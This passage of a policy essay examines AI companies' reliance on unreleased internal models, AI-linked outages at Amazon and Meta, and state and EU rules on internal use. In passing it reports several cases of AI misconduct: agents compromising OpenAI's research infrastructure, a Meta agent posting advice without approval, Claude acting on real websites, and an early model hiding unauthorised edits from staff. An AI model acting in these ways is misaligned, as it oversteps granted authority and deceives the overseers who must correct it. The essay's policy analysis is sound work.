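The link between AI and Amazon's outages is weaker, and the company disputes most of it. The Financial Times reported that Kiro caused an AWS interruption in December 2025, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

Amazon blamed the interruption on a person who had set access permissions incorrectly, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It did not specify which tool had carried out the damaging action. Its explanation doesn't rule out a role for Kiro, because an agent can do damage with excessive permissions that a person gave it by mistake. Amazon said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

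In a separate incident in March 2026, more than 22,000 users reported trouble with Amazon's shopping site, and some could not check out or see prices, according to Fortune (2026). A briefing note for an engineering meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to a Financial Times story carried by Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

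Amazon replied that only one of the outages discussed at the meeting had involved an AI tool and that AI-written code had caused none of them. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. But its reply covered only one week of outages, while the note described several months, so the two accounts don't fully contradict each other.

In the one case Amazon acknowledged, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The same month, a Meta employee also followed incorrect advice, which an AI agent had posted on an internal forum without the approval of the colleague who had prompted it. Futurism's *Panic Stations* reported that for almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data without authorisation. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, but said that nobody had mishandled user data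 and that the agent had made no technical changes itself.

In both cases a person acted on AI advice without checking it well enough. Counts of AI-written code would not measure this form of reliance. An engineer who read the outdated wiki directly might have made the same mistake, so even the acknowledged Amazon case doesn't prove that Amazon would have avoided the outage without AI. Nor has anyone shown that Amazon's target for weekly AI use led the engineer to consult the tool.

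### OpenAI restricts Astra

OpenAI's restrictions on its models in the summer of 2026 come closer to a test of what happens when a company loses an unreleased model. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training on 20 July. The service, which runs programs in separate, controlled environments, was then restored with much tighter limits. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

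Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new limits. Until 6 August, most of the remaining computing for Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements. The initial fall shows how much the researchers needed the container service, but they needed it to train models, with or without an AI assistant's help.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted researchers' use of Astra itself to higher-security environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell another 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

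These percentages also reveal how large the other models' allocation had been. If Astra-class models began with 100 units of computing power, they lost 59.2. Other models gained 85% of that amount, or about 50.3 units. Since those 50.3 units were a 17.2% increase, the other models must have started with about 293 units:

0.85 × 0.592 / 0.172 ≈ 2.9

Other models already had about 2.9 times as much computing power as Astra-class models. Astra's share of total computing power fell from about 25% to 11%, while the total fell by only about 2%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* concluded that restricting one model may redirect computing power to other research without slowing the overall pace.

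But the figures show how OpenAI redirected computing power, not how staff coped without an assistant. A researcher who had been training Astra could move the chips to an experiment on another model and use the same coding agent for both. The replacement experiments may also have been less valuable, even though they used nearly as much computing power. To measure dependence on Astra as an assistant, OpenAI would need to compare how much Astra's regular users got done before and after losing it, and it hasn't published that comparison.

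Anthropic imposed a different kind of restriction in October 2026, when it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The suspension did not stop staff from using Claude for their work, but testers may have had to replace live websites with simulated ones, which would make some evaluations less realistic.

The restrictions at both companies show that a developer can limit its models when it finds a serious problem, even if doing so sets back its own research. The August restriction probably set back OpenAI's research only modestly, because most of the computing power could be used for other work. The decision would have been harder if the restriction had also stopped most researchers from writing code.

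### Dependence on one model or on any good agent

Staff may depend heavily on coding agents without needing a particular model. The developers in METR's trial objected to working without any AI, and METR did not ask them to switch products. Microsoft moved many engineers from Claude Code to Copilot CLI without any reported stoppage. It had rolled out both tools in early 2026, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), so the replacement was already available. Meta's engineers also began moving from Claude to MetaCode.

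Orosz reported that Uber, Pinterest, Stripe and other companies were replacing some proprietary models with cheaper open ones, whose weights anyone can download. The companies also used software that sends each request to a suitable model. An engineer at such a company may not know which model wrote a piece of code. If one supplier raises its prices, the company can send more requests elsewhere.

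This argument is strong for released models, which often have competitors of similar ability, but weaker for a model well ahead of everything on sale. Suppose staff give an unreleased agent 100 tasks a week and it completes 80. If the best public agent could complete 75 of those 80, losing the unreleased one would hardly matter. If it could complete only 30, staff would have to do the other 50 themselves or leave them undone. Anthropic's staff may have faced a large gap like this with Mythos Preview, which was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at some research tasks.

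The gap between a company's unreleased model and public models usually shrinks when the company releases the model or a competitor catches up. The company may by then be using another unreleased model, so its staff could always depend on early access without depending on any one model for long. They could still switch to a public model in an emergency, but it would be harder if they had already planned their projects around what the newer model could do.

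## What laws and safety frameworks require for internal use

OpenAI acted on its own judgement when it restricted its researchers' use of Astra. Three US states and the European Union now have rules that cover how a developer uses its own models. Companies mostly have to publish how they manage the risks and report to officials. None of the three state laws requires a company to get approval before its staff start using a new model.

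### California: a public plan and confidential summaries

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control.

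The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". These duties would apply even if the company never released its model.

The law does not define "extensively", so a company has some freedom to decide when the review is due. Suppose it gives a new agent to 50 researchers, then to 500 engineers who ask for it, and finally tells all 10,000 of its developers to use it by default. The use is surely extensive by the end, so a staff mandate could bring a model under this provision even though the law never mentions mandates.

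Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final vote. Outsiders can still read how a company plans to assess the risk.

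A company must publish a summary of the findings when it deploys a model. This law defines deployment as making the model available to third parties, which excludes staff use and access given to outsiders mainly to evaluate the model. Staff use alone therefore did not require Anthropic to publish a report during the six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including those that happen during internal use. Most types of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Early versions of Mythos Preview hid unauthorised edits from staff, but Anthropic would have to report such behaviour only if it also showed materially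 higher catastrophic risk.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For comparison, Meta was paying Anthropic at least $1 million every four hours in the summer of 2026.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who objected to using an unreleased agent would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

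### New York and Illinois: filings and audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law more closely, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the two laws' lists of internal-use topics are almost identical. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the quarterly summaries, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

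The New York office has somewhat more control than California's, because under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer needs the office's agreement to use a different reporting schedule. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each.

A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even if only its staff use the model. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so the state won't learn from it which models employees use.

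Illinois has the strongest outside check, an annual independent audit. Its governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, and the law takes effect at the start of 2027, but developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a framework and begin the audits. Neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The California State Assembly's *SB 53* describes an earlier version of that state's bill that would have required annual audits from 2030.

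Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors check compliance with the whole section on frameworks, which includes the internal-use provisions. The developer must give auditors all the material they reasonably need, without redactions, but can require them to read it on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

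How much an audit reveals depends on what the company promised. If its framework requires the safety team to approve any model before more than 100 employees use it, the auditor can compare the approvals with access records. Without a rule like this, the auditor has no commitment about internal access to check those records against.

### The EU code and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classifies as models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission, developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025.

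The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines "use" to include the developer's own use. Signatories agree to use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must watch for these risks throughout the model's life and run lighter tests at points they define, such as when more people get access. The code also lists the number of users and the level of human oversight as possible sources of risk.

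The strictest duties come later. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and give the EU's AI Office a report on it by about the same time. The report must describe how the model has been used, including in developing or overseeing other models. If DeepMind's engineers had relied on Argon before its release, the AI Office could have learned this from the report, but probably only around the time customers got the model.

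*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls it an open question whether the AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company, and sets out arguments on both sides. The Act covers providers that put an AI system into service, which could include an in-house tool, and it can also apply when people in the EU use a system's output. But it exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market.

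The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a model as being on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk.

A company-wide mandate could weaken a developer's claim to the research exemption. An agent that only helps researchers design experiments might qualify. But if the company tells its lawyers and recruiters to use the same agent, the company would have a hard time arguing that scientific research is the agent's sole purpose.

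| Rule | Does internal use alone trigger a duty? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, a framework and regular summaries | The framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, a framework, summaries and a filing | The framework |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Yes, summaries and a filing, then a framework and audits from 2028 | The framework and a redacted audit report |
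| EU code, for signatories | Yes, continuous risk assessment, but the main report comes with market release | Summaries of the framework and report, where needed to manage risk |

### What companies promise to check

The state laws let each developer set its own thresholds, so the requirements depend largely on the companies' frameworks. For AI research, these thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. According to Pistillo, companies have committed to testing whether a model can automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher (Anthropic's wording) or make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Whether a model crosses such a threshold does not depend on how many employees use it, so a model that thousands rely on could still fall below it.

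Anthropic's 24-hour review is the clearest check that any of the companies has described running before staff get a model. It does not depend on how many employees will use the model.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers important agents that only its staff use, if they substantially advance capability. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. "Large-scale" could equally mean the number of agents running or the number of employees using the models.

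Companies revise these documents often. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed version 1.1 of Meta's framework, which Meta has since replaced. Pistillo notes that version 2, from 2026, defines internal deployment as covering models available exclusively to Meta's own personnel. Charnock and colleagues criticised this kind of narrow definition because it stops applying once customers get access. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 also relies on capabilities, including a model's ability to do expert work autonomously.

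These thresholds are reasonable for deciding whether a model is dangerous, but they are a poor guide to whether a company could easily stop using it. A model could pass every capability test even if its developer had no plan for how its engineers would work if the company had to withdraw it.

### Assessors inside the companies

Some outsiders now have more access than any of these rules require. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

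In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Outside testers had already found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

An assessor with an employee's access could presumably see how staff use a model each day, which a quarterly summary might leave out. But these assessors are there at the company's invitation, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator that can give orders. If the assessors found that researchers could no longer manage without an unreleased model, they could publish the finding, subject to redactions, but could not make the company reduce its reliance.

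### What a regulator could ask for

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. It suggests starting with four measures:

- how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions
- incidents in which AI systems subvert their developers' instructions or controls
- how companies divide their computing power among different uses
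- the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, instead of staff

A regulator would need several of these measures because different changes can have the same effect on the spending measure. Suppose a laboratory spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers, so capital's share is 80%. If agents take over half of the researchers' work and the company moves $500 million from salaries to computing, the share rises to 90%. It would also reach 90% if the company kept every researcher and spent $9 billion on computing to train a larger model. Records of how researchers spend their time could help a regulator tell the two cases apart.

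The paper also proposes measuring the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A company could recheck a sample of AI-written changes and count the errors its reviewers missed. If missed errors rose while staff were letting AI make more important decisions, the gap would probably be widening.

To measure a company's dependence on unreleased models, a regulator would also need figures for each model, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not published for their staff's work. It could ask which tasks would stop if the company withdrew an unreleased model tomorrow, and have the company test its answer by switching a few teams to a public model for a week.

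Companies may not object to all such reporting. OpenAI has called for mandatory public tracking of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Publishing the figures would let outsiders compare companies, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that commercial sensitivity and employees' privacy could justify sharing some metrics only with auditors or a few officials.

### Should companies have to disclose their mandates?

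None of the three state laws regulates company instructions that staff use AI, or requires companies to disclose them. The EU code comes closest, since one of its examples of a healthy risk culture is incentives that discourage staff who assess systemic risk from taking excessive risks. A company that rated those employees on how much they used its newest model might struggle to meet that standard, because the rating would reward them for clearing the model quickly. The code does not apply the same idea to ordinary engineers.

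Employment law can also limit how a company scores its staff on AI use. A company that counts AI use against people who took protected leave may be breaking the law, as the Meta employees allege in their lawsuit. However, employment law does not address whether a company comes to depend on its own unreleased model.

The best argument for disclosure of mandates is that usage figures are hard to interpret without it. An auditor who learns that 90% of engineers use an unreleased agent each week also needs to know whether they chose it, had a quota to meet or lost access to all other tools. Disclosure would also take little work, because the company already has the memos and review guidance. The public now depends on leaks to journalists, which are more common at some companies than at others.

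The main argument against requiring companies to disclose their AI-use mandates is that mandates are a poor indicator of dependence on AI. Anthropic's staff use AI heavily without any publicly known mandate, while some Microsoft and Meta employees met theirs by doing work nobody needed. A disclosure rule could also miss much of the pressure on staff. Google let managers decide how to count AI use, and a company that had to publish formal targets might drop them and have managers make the same demands in conversation. Publishing targets could also lead companies to compete to look the most automated.

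These objections are stronger against public disclosure of mandates alone than against a confidential report covering both mandates and reliance. Developers could use the summaries they already send to the states to list each unreleased model in wide internal use, the number of staff using it, any instruction to use it and the best available replacement. This would add perhaps a page every three months, though officials would still need an auditor or an embedded assessor to check the information.
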